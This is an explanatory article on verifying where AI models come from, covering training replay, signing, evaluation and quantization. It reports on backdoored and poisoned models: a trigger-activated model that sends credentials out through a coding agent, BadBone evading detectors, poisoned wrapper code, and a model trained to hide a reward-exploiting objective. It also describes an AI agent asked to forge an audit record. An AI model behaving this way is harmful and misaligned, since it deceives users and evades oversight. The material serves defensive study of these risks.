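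The researchers inserted, removed and replaced training text in test runs, and report near-certain detection of any amount of tampering large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. That claim depends on how the tampering is spread across training steps, and they spread it evenly. If the software had a 1% chance of checking each step, it would detect tampering in 250 steps about 92% of the time, but tampering in only ten steps less than 10% of the time.

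The researchers' mathematical guarantee is weaker still. It allows for an attacker who finds a change that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The check then compares one randomly chosen weight, which the attacker may not have altered. In experiments on a 100-million-parameter model, the researchers searched for such changes and found none that both left the fingerprint unchanged and meaningfully altered the model's output.

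The checking software runs on the trainer's machine, so the trainer could try to make it produce false records. Liu and Sharma disguise the code of its signing component and assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. As a trial, they asked an AI coding agent to produce a valid record for a run with undeclared data, and the agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. Their design could use cryptographic proofs instead of the disguised component, but the version they measured relies on the disguise.

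### Trusting the place where the training happened

Liu and Sharma's outsider relies partly on an attestation from a component that the trainer supposedly cannot control. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on such an attestation. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, such as the number of passes through the data, to a separate platform. The platform trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes every input and output, and signs a bill of materials listing the hashes.

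With AIBoMGen, nobody needs to repeat the training, so differences in rounding do not matter. The platform records the inputs itself, so the developer cannot misreport them. In tests, AIBoMGen reliably detected later changes to the files and added negligible training time.

This works only if developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. They must use approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression on tables and images, using only the TensorFlow framework. The researchers call the system a proof of concept and do not intend it for production. The fine-tuning firm in the letter-sorting example could not use it without a new workflow.

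The buyer also has to trust the platform's operator, and an attacker could hijack the platform, like the training cluster in Cesarano and Monperrus's example. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Other systems use secure hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement about the code it is running. Buyers then need to trust the operator less, and developers could run more of their own code. But this ties training to particular chips, and Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

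### Proving each step

A cryptographic proof lets the buyer check a training run without trusting the trainer's computer or repeating its work. The trainer writes the rules of a training step as a system of equations and uses the private data and weights to compute a proof that the equations hold. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the data or weights, which is why cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, published by Akgul, Borg and colleagues in October 2025, applies this method to LoRA fine-tuning and links the proofs to records of the data's origin.

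Proofs can cover every training step, so they can catch tampering confined to a single step, which a sample of replays could miss. They are also the natural choice when the auditor must not see the data, as with customers' letters.

The main drawback is that the proofs are slow. VeriLoRA, a similar system for LoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step, according to its developers' figures as cited by Xia and colleagues. At that speed, proving a 300-step job would take 10 to 21 hours. Xia and colleagues' own training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds each, or 17 minutes for 300 steps. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different set-ups, but a gap this large explains why Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical.

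A proof also covers only the rules written into its equations. If the equations leave out the requirement that every batch come from the committed dataset, a trainer can use other data and still produce a valid proof. Xia and colleagues saw the same weakness when they removed parts of their own replay-based checker. Without the original model's identifier, the checker did not detect that the trainer had swapped in a different model.

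### What a match leaves open

A match at one step shows that the declared procedure, applied to the recorded data and earlier state, produces the recorded later state. If every step matches, from the declared starting point to the released file, the declared training produced the released weights. Because the replay must use the committed data, a full match also shows that the weights were trained on that data, which a dataset commitment alone does not show.

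A faithful replay of training on poisoned documents reproduces the poisoned model, with every hash matching, so a match does not show that the data is clean. The audit by Xia and colleagues does not cover harmful data that the client has committed to. Donaghy and colleagues claim to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, which is a narrower and more defensible claim than detecting backdoors in general.

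They also go too far in writing that the audit lets people be certain which biases may be present in the model. Auditors can know exactly which documents went into the model without knowing what is hidden in them. Open-1B's training mix holds 332 million documents, about two-thirds of its tokens come from general web pages, and Gensyn relied mainly on the quality filters of the original datasets.

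Liu and Sharma make no claim about the model a run starts from, and in fine-tuning, a backdoor already in the original weights would survive a perfect replay. A replay that uses the trainer's own software can also repeat that software's faults. The match applies only to the file at the end of the run, so a quantized copy needs its own check.

For the company with the letter-sorting model, replay is realistic for only part of the chain. The fine-tuning firm could switch on deterministic arithmetic, save checkpoints and let an auditor with the same type of GPU replay some or even all of its steps. The original developer's run probably can't be checked this way, because exact replay needs deterministic arithmetic and records made during training, which nobody can add afterwards.

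## What can evaluation add to the records?

The company with the letter-sorting model needs only the model and some letters to evaluate it, even if the original developer kept no records that anyone could replay. Evaluation adds to records and replays, which concern a model's origin, by examining its behaviour, including harmful behaviour that arose from an honest process.

Suppose that clerks had given low priority to complaints written in poor English, and that the fine-tuning firm's model had learned to do the same from their decisions. A data audit would find genuine letters with the labels the clerks gave them, and every replayed training step would match the original. But a tester who submitted the same complaint in good and in poor English would soon notice that the model gave the poorly written version lower priority.

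Testers found a difference of this general kind in Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. Such a comparison can't show whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model picked it up from ordinary training text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes more generally that malicious changes and innocent failures can both produce a model that behaves normally until certain conditions arise.

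### The rule of three

Suppose the company tests its model on 3,000 letters and the model sorts them all correctly. The true error rate could still be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

1. If the model gets a fraction *p* of letters wrong, it gets one letter right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent letters right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
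3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound for 3,000 letters is 0.1%, because a model with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in 3,000 letters more than 95% of the time. If the company handles 10,000 letters a day, the bound still allows ten mistakes daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

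The tests have to be independent. If the testers took 100 letters and reworded each of them 30 times, the model might handle all 30 versions of a letter the same way. The 3,000 tests would then be worth little more than 100 independent ones, which gives a bound of 3%. The scoring also has to be correct, and AI models used as scorers may make the same errors as each other.

The bound also applies only to letters like those in the test. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is in Welsh and the model misfiles every Welsh letter. A random test of 3,000 letters would contain about three of them, but one time in 20 it would contain none, so the model would get a perfect score. Testing Welsh letters separately would reveal the problem. If the model correctly sorts all 300 Welsh letters in a test, its error rate on Welsh letters is probably below 1%.

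### A trigger that the test set almost never contains

Testers can plan for Welsh letters because they know that some customers write in Welsh, but they do not know an attacker's trigger. Suppose a backdoored model approves any letter containing an odd phrase that appears by chance in one genuine letter in ten million. A test of 3,000 random letters has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, so its probability of missing the backdoor is 0.9997.

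The rule of three still gives a correct answer here, since the model's error rate on ordinary letters is below 0.1%. But the attacker puts the phrase in every letter he writes, and the model gets all of those wrong.

Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to test at 1,000 a second. The trigger could also be a customer's name or a future date rather than a phrase, as ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* points out.

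In work published in October 2026, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery made a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, and ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model made the harmful call the researchers had planted on all 50 prompts containing the trigger, and did the right thing on all 50 ordinary requests. In the demonstration, the harmful call sent a project's credentials to an outside server. The project cost less than $50. The company's warning covers any model with edited weights, including "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove their ability to refuse requests. Many people download these without checking what else has changed.

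By the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so neither figure proves that the failure rate is zero. But the researchers' trials with a smaller model support the same conclusion. In one set of three runs, the trigger worked 75% to 98% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99% to 100%. A buyer who tested any of these models on normal work would have had no reason to reject it.

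ProjectDiscovery claims that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like this. The results support that claim for tests of ordinary work, but less well for a company's other defences, because the stolen credentials had to leave over the network. Regardless of the model's weights, a firewall that let the coding agent contact only approved addresses might have stopped the theft.

### Six defences against BadBone

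Some evaluation tools look for backdoors directly, rather than relying on a tester to find the trigger by chance. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six published defences on image classifiers backdoored for the study.

The attack targets visual prompt learning, a way of adapting a large "backbone" model without changing its weights. The user instead learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every picture. This pattern, called a prompt, steers the model towards the user's task. The backdoor works only when a picture carries both a learned prompt and the attacker's trigger, which was a small white square in the main experiments. Without a prompt, the trigger had no more effect on the backdoored backbone than on a clean model.

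With a prompt added, the backdoor was reliable. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored model put 98.7% of the pictures with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. It also classified 91% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 52% for the clean model, because the attackers had trained their backbone on similar pictures. A buyer who compared the two models' accuracy on this task would therefore have chosen the backdoored one.

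The researchers backdoored ResNet18, ResNet50 and the more heavily trained BiT-M-RN50. They made two versions of each model. One classifies images containing the trigger as a chosen class, and the other misclassifies them without a set target. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD are designed to detect backdoors, and NAD, CLP and D-BR to remove them.

| Defence | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 | Rated all six clean, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 against an alarm threshold of 2 |
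| ABS | 6 | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | 6 | 98% and 100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | 6 | Left the attack largely working; on one ResNet50 model its success rate was 99.1% afterwards |
| CLP | 1 | Suppressed the backdoor, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | 1 | Failed to remove the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

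MNTD's success with BiT-M-RN50 is the best result in the table, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers report MNTD's results only for backdoored models. The figures therefore do not show how often it would wrongly flag a clean BiT-M-RN50. CLP's result does not help a buyer who needs the model to work.

It remains unclear why the three detectors failed on the adapted models. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains the clean verdicts by saying that users scan the model before they adapt it, while the backdoor is still dormant. That would be a real danger in practice, but it cannot explain these results, because Yang and colleagues say that they gave the detectors the adapted model, in which the trigger works. They too attribute most of the failures to dormancy, and their explanation has the same problem.

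The researchers also tested only image classifiers, and they tried the defences only on versions adapted to CIFAR-10. The attacker needs a good idea of the user's task, and the user must follow the attacker's instructions for matching the model's original classes to the new ones. When the researchers prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the user's task was CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79% of the time. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 11.5%, so the user would have noticed a problem. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

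None of this gives a miss probability for language-model scanners, such as the one Microsoft said in February 2026 it was laying the groundwork for. But BadBone shows that a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been shown to catch.

### Do training data make testers better?

An auditor who can search the training data might find the trigger there. If the same odd phrase appears in 250 otherwise unrelated documents, a tester can put it in a prompt and see what the model does. A single test would then cover a phrase that 3,000 random letters had a 0.03% chance of including. A strange answer from the model can also give the auditor something to search for in the data.

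In the best-known trial of this kind of investigation, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a program that scores the model's answers but makes systematic errors. The researchers first taught their model about these errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit errors that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

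Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the objective. They searched the data, tested the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

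The exercise is weak evidence that data records make evaluation stronger. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot separate the benefits of the two. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally good teams failed, the chance of it being the team with the least access would be one in four.

The newer *AuditBench* (2026) used many more models, 56 in all, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it send prompts and read answers. This suggests that access to weights may matter less than the 2025 exercise implies, at least for an AI investigator. Models that learned their behaviour from written documents were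 also easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Since Marks and colleagues used documents to teach their model about reward models, the teams that audited it may have had a relatively easy case.

A better test of whether data access helps would give every team the weights and a random half of the teams the data as well. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for data access rests mainly on the explanation of how it would help, which is convincing for a trigger that stands out in the data but less so for one that doesn't.

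The successful teams also had the data itself, which most records don't include. A dataset hash or a bill of materials would have given them nothing to search, though the hash would have let them check that they were searching the committed data rather than a cleaned copy. In the letter-sorting example, the fine-tuning firm might let an outside tester search its letters under a confidentiality agreement, but the tester probably still couldn't search the original developer's data.

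### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They say an organisation should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the one originally published, and then test the model. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

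Testing can show that two models are different if they reliably give different answers to even one prompt, but it cannot show that they are the same, because a backdoored copy may match the original on every prompt anyone tries. Help Net Security describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changes to about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a lasting backdoor. Changes like these may not affect any test score, but they change the file's hash, so comparing hashes is a much better way to detect them.

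An illustrative calculation supports the advice for rare triggers. Suppose that one in 100 models from unknown uploaders has a backdoor, and that 99% of backdoored models and 99.9% of clean ones pass the company's tests. If a model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor falls only from 1% to 0.99%. If the company instead gets its model from a source where one in 100,000 has a backdoor, the probability is a thousand times lower than 1% before the company runs any tests.

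The numbers are very different for ordinary faults. Suppose 20% of the available models sort letters too badly to be useful, and 2% of these pass the tests, compared with 95% of the good ones. A pass then cuts the probability of having a bad model from 20% to about 0.5%. A signature would hardly change that probability, because honest publishers also release models that sort letters badly.

The advice makes sense as an order of steps, because checking a signature takes little time and the company cannot connect anyone else's test report to its own copy until it knows which file it has. It would be wrong as a ranking of importance, since for many users poor performance is a more likely problem than a backdoor. To address behaviour, the guidance also recommends monitoring after deployment and using controls, such as input filters and human oversight, that an organisation can update faster than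 it can retrain a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA followed this guidance in December with Model Risk Bench, a set of shared risk definitions, evaluations and training methods that it developed with Microsoft and other partners.

A more serious difficulty is that the original publisher may be the attacker. In BadBone's scenario, the model's provider plants the backdoor, so a signature would confirm only that the user had received exactly the file the provider meant to send. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, point out that most developers do not disclose the training data and that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training. For such models, provenance, as the guidance uses the term, goes back only as far as the publisher.

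The company's copy fails the guidance's first check because the volunteer who quantized it did not sign it. Even if he had, his signature would provide little evidence about the fine-tuning firm's weights. The company could record an open risk and continue, but it would do better to make its own quantized copy from the firm's original file and test that copy.

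## What does a signed release prove?

Before the company in the letter-sorting example makes its own quantized copy, it has to download the fine-tuning firm's original files and check that nobody has replaced them on the hub. A signature can confirm this because it shows that whoever controlled a particular key or account approved exactly these files, though it doesn't show that the files are any good.

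### Signing and checking, step by step

A model release usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature for the whole set. If the firm signed each file separately, a user could end up with settings from one version and weights from another, and both signatures would be valid.

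The publisher's software goes through these steps:

1. It hashes every file. It can hash very large files in portions, so that several processors share the work.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed order and layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
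4. If the publisher uses a service with a public log, the software records the signature there.

The user's software then does the checking before it loads the model:

1. It checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from the signer the user expects.
2. It checks the log entry, if there is one.
3. It hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, it rejects the model.

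CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading, because files can change in between. The second check can be slow for a big model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares hashing test files during the download with hashing them afterward. For 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing afterward added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. For 14 gigabytes, the extra pass took 13 seconds.

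### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a publisher signs with the same secret key for years. Anyone who steals that key can sign files in the publisher's name, possibly for a long time before anyone notices.

With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the signer instead logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that account. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes, and the signer's software discards the secret key after using it. Sigstore also keeps a public log of identities and signatures, which the user's software consults when it checks a model (*Sentry*, 2025).

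The log entry shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired, so users can still check the signature years later. The fine-tuning firm can also search the log for signatures in its name that it never made, but this helps only if somebody at the firm does so.

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher has to protect | The secret key, for years | The account used to log in |
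| What the user has to know | The publisher's public key or certificate | The publisher's account and login provider |
| What a thief can do | Sign until the publisher withdraws the key and users find out | Sign for as long as he controls the account |

Short-lived certificates are the better choice for most publishers, because companies already have to protect their accounts and can lock a thief out of them. Kliukovkin notes an exception for computers cut off from the internet, which cannot reach Sigstore's public services and must use stored keys or ordinary certificates.

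### A common format for model signatures

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a standard format for these signatures in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They developed it at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) with engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. An OMS signature file contains the manifest and a signature over the whole manifest. In future, it may also contain optional notes. OMS works with any model format and can also cover datasets.

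OMS lets the publisher sign with Sigstore, a company certificate, a bare key or a self-signed certificate. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so it is useful only if the user has another reason to believe it belongs to the publisher. Users therefore learn little from an OMS signature until they know which kind of key was used to make it.

CoSAI wants publishers to sign more than a list of hashes. Its paper distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. It also describes three levels of maturity:

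- At level 1, the publisher signs the model's files.
- At level 2, signatures form a chain. The fine-tuning firm's signature would refer to the signed original model, and a signature on a quantized copy would refer to the firm's model.
- At level 3, publishers sign structured statements about how they made and tested the model, and users' software applies rules to them. The company could automatically reject any model without a signed test report for those exact weights.

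OMS began at level 1, and in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still described fields for training data sources and model versions as future work. Even at level 3, a signed test score is only a claim by the signer. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is that users trust the signer less afterwards, which doesn't help those who have already relied on the score.

### Who signs models and who checks them

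Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA says in CoSAI's paper that every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. IBM signed every version of its Granite 4.0 language models that it published on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting OMS.

These examples don't show that signing is common. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found that software signatures in general are rare and often poorly made. IBM still describes model signing as experimental and warns that the feature may change in ways that break existing setups.

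Signature checking is further behind. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, chooses it for an application or uses it to make another model. But Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing the check is still manual when a server downloads a model at start-up. He has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models, and its developers were still reviewing the proposal.

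In the strict mode of Kliukovkin's design, the model doesn't start if the signature is missing or the checking software crashes. This matters because an attacker who can replace a model in storage can also delete the signature next to it. But strict mode also lets that attacker keep the model from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, and for most uses an outage is better than a tampered model. His design also has a mode that only warns, but he says it provides no guarantee of integrity and should be temporary.

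### A signature is not a production record

A signature on a file identifies who approved it, while provenance describes how it was made. The difference matters when the attacker is the person with the right to publish. SLSA, a specification against software tampering, gives the example of The Great Suspender, a program whose published version was not built from the expected source code. If the attacker had signed that version with the publisher's account, the signature would have been valid. Provenance from a trustworthy build platform would have named the actual source, so users could have seen that it was the wrong one.

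That protection depends on how hard the provenance is to forge. SLSA grades builds from level 1 to level 3. Higher levels set stricter security requirements for the build platform, making it harder for an attacker to forge provenance or keep access to the platform. Separate guidelines cover securing the platform from level 3 upwards.

Two imaginary platforms show why such requirements matter. Both sign a provenance record for every build. On one, the build script can read the signing key, so an attacker who adds a line to the script can steal the key and sign false records. The other keeps the key where the script can't read it and starts every build on a clean machine. A malicious script there can still corrupt its own build's output, but it can't forge the record or infect the next build.

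A SLSA level applies to a build, not to its inputs. If the company used a quantization program built at level 3, it would have good evidence about where the program came from but none about the weights it fed into it.

### Why the user has to name the signer

Anyone, including an attacker, can create a valid signature, so the user's software has to check that the signature came from the expected signer. With Sigstore, it also has to check that the expected login provider verified the signer's account. Sigstore accepts logins from several providers, and an attacker might get a careless or compromised one to confirm that he owns the firm's email address.

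IBM's instructions show how easily users could miss this step. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* provides a command that includes the expected IBM account and login provider. For Granite 5.0 onwards, the command checks that the signer's certificate leads back to DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to many organisations. The user must then compare the certificate fingerprints on the screen with those IBM lists. Someone who skips the comparison learns only that a customer of DigiCert signed the model.

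The same applies to provenance. Suppose an attacker builds a malicious program on a reputable public build platform. The platform signs a truthful provenance record that names the attacker's source code. A user who accepts any valid record from that platform would accept the program, so the user has to specify the expected source as well as the builder.

Checking only who signed a model is not enough because, as Kliukovkin points out, everything an approved publisher has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an old version with a known flaw, or another of the publisher's models. His design therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true of changes to the files, but a dishonest hub could still deliver the wrong signed model to a user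 who checks only the signer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing is a very strong control against someone swapping a file on the hub. If the user names the right signer, model and version, an attacker has to steal a key, take over an account or break the cryptography. The signature makes no difference against several other threats.

A signature does not rule out bad data. If the fine-tuning firm unknowingly trained on poisoned letters, it would sign the poisoned model in good faith. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the data and the training.

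If the publisher is the attacker, as in BadBone's scenario, the company's check will still pass, though the signature makes it hard for the publisher to deny later that it released the model. Anyone who converts a model can also sign a tampered copy, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out for quantized models.

An attacker can also misuse the signing process without stealing a key. CoSAI cites SolarWinds as a case of leaked keys, but SLSA lists it as an attack on the build platform, where the intruders had placed their implant. Such an implant alters the software before the signing step, so the company's own process signs the altered version. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented this, because the legitimate process would have logged in and signed as usual.

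CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. The first signature would expose a change that an insider made between the two signings. But it would not help if the attacker already controlled the training machines.

Finally, the files may change after the check. Kliukovkin's design checks a model once, when its server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files later. If only the model's program then restarts, it loads the altered files without a new check.

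### Files outside the manifest

A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest, and an application depends on more than the weights. In the letter-sorting example, a prompt template contains the model's instructions for treating each letter, and a short script turns the model's output into a label such as "urgent". An attacker who alters the script can have certain letters marked as approved without changing the model.

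Arif, Lou and Zheng studied attacks of this kind in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026). They left the models unchanged and altered the "wrapper" code that handles prompts and answers, along with the configuration file that the code reads. The hidden behaviour appeared only when both files contained matching parts, so someone who inspected either file alone would probably have missed it. In most tests, the hidden behaviour only added a visible banner to the model's answers, as a harmless stand-in for something worse. The researchers also put a demonstration on Hugging Face, where it triggered no security warning.

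They tested the attack on fifteen models, from small open ones to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4-mini. With no defence, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in their main test. When the defender had signed the model but not the wrapper and configuration files, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. It is unclear why the figure fell, since a signature on the weights has no effect on the altered files. The researchers say the trigger itself worked every time, and the figures reflect how software formatted, read and filtered the answers.

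Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the entire bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack "by construction". They tested only partial signing, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than a test result. The argument is sound if the original bundle was clean, since any later change to the wrapper would change its hash. But in their scenario the attacker uploads a modified copy of someone else's application, and could sign that copy himself. The check would stop him only if the user expected the original publisher's signature.

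They add that people rarely sign whole bundles on open hubs, where they treat templates and settings as files to edit freely. The company in the example will also sometimes want to adjust its prompt and script. It could make its own manifest of everything it runs, including the fine-tuning firm's files, and sign a new one after each approved change.

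## Does the evidence still apply to the copy that people run?

The company in the letter-sorting example runs a version of the original developer's weights that was fine-tuned and then quantized. Each step produced a new file with a new hash. Suppose that both the developer and the firm had signed, documented and tested their work. The table shows which of these files each piece of evidence would cover.

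| Evidence | Original weights | Fine-tuned weights | Volunteer's quantized copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | Valid | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |
| Developer's test report | Applies | Needs repeating | Needs repeating |
| Replay of the fine-tuning | Takes them as given | Applies | Applies only if someone verifies the quantization |
| Firm's signature | Doesn't match | Valid | Doesn't match |
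| Firm's test report | Doesn't apply | Applies | Needs repeating |

A replay or a data audit concerns a file's history, which every copy made from that file shares. If someone verifies that the volunteer's copy came from the firm's weights, the company can rely on that earlier history too. Test results don't automatically apply to the copy, because even an honest conversion can change how the model behaves.

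### Old test results, new files

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals. *SafeGene* (2026) compared models from five families before and after fine-tuning on four tasks, and found that fine-tuning often raised the success rate of attacks. The average rate after fine-tuning was about 40%, and the paper's proposed repair lowered it to 28%.

Quantization can have a similar effect without visible loss of quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The worst case was a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Its answers scored 8 points higher on a standard measure of similarity to reference texts, but its refusal rate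 fell by 68 points.

Seven of the nine cases were in GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit format, although these two formats accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. None of the six models showed the pattern in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers, though one still failed the study's wider safety screen. The study covers models of up to about 7 billion parameters and relies on AI judges. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers without overturning any of the nine cases.

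Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that quantizing Qwen3-4B changed its behavior unevenly. In a plain 4-bit version, compliance with deceptive requests rose from 43% to 54%, while the score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point. Compliance with dangerous or inappropriate requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% in that version but fell to 11.0% in the AWQ version. Each test used 300 prompts, so the differences of about four points could be chance, but the 11-point rise is less likely to be.

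The company therefore can't correct the firm's old test results by subtracting a standard amount for quantization. It has to rerun the important tests, including the safety tests, on the exact file it will use. This takes far less computing than training did.

### Can anyone rebuild the quantized file?

An outsider can check that the copy came from the firm's weights by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes, if the volunteer recorded what he did. Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers provide enough information for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer. Two had no GGUF weights, leaving 198.

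The researchers examined one file from each repository and looked for four inputs: the source weights, the version of the quantizing program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment. The build environment includes the compiler, the processor type and certain arithmetic settings. None of the 198 repositories supplied all four inputs.

This result is partly due to the file format, because GGUF has no field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting. Source weights and any calibration data were easier to find, and outsiders could get them for 148 repositories. That count is generous because Liu and Tsai accepted a parent model's weights for some fine-tuned models.

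The score of 0 out of 198 means that the records are incomplete, not that nobody can reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight of them: a Q4_K_M version and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, which left out two details, they got one exact match.

- **The exact recipe.** "Q4_K_M" names a standard recipe, but for three of the models the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision. The finished file's header lists these choices, so a rebuilder can copy them.
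- **Fused arithmetic.** Some processors can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0 with two roundings, because 1.2321 first becomes 1.23. With one rounding it gives 0.0021.

Such tiny differences matter because the quantizer stores weights in small blocks, each with a shared scale, and searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. If two scales are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the quantizer picks, and that shifts every weight in the block.

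Once Liu and Tsai supplied both details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the usual type in PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs. Two of the three arm64 failures occurred because the two processor types encode blocks of zeros differently, although the values are the same. The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release whose output also depends on which instructions the publisher's processor supports. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups, and none reproduced it.

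In a further test, switching off fused arithmetic made each of the four formats identical on both types of processor. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750. But in September 2026, llama.cpp still did not switch off fused arithmetic by default.

Calibration was harder to reproduce. Before quantizing a model, many publishers run it on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the results in a file called an importance matrix. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text and the same llama.cpp release, but none of the matrix's 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by about one part in 18,000, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights in the quantized model. Publishers therefore have to share the matrix itself.

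These results come from a few models and from quantization on CPUs. Liu and Tsai did not test AWQ or GPTQ, the formats in which Kadadekar found most of the hidden losses of refusal. Software for those formats runs on GPUs and may not give repeatable results.

### Why an approximate match isn't enough

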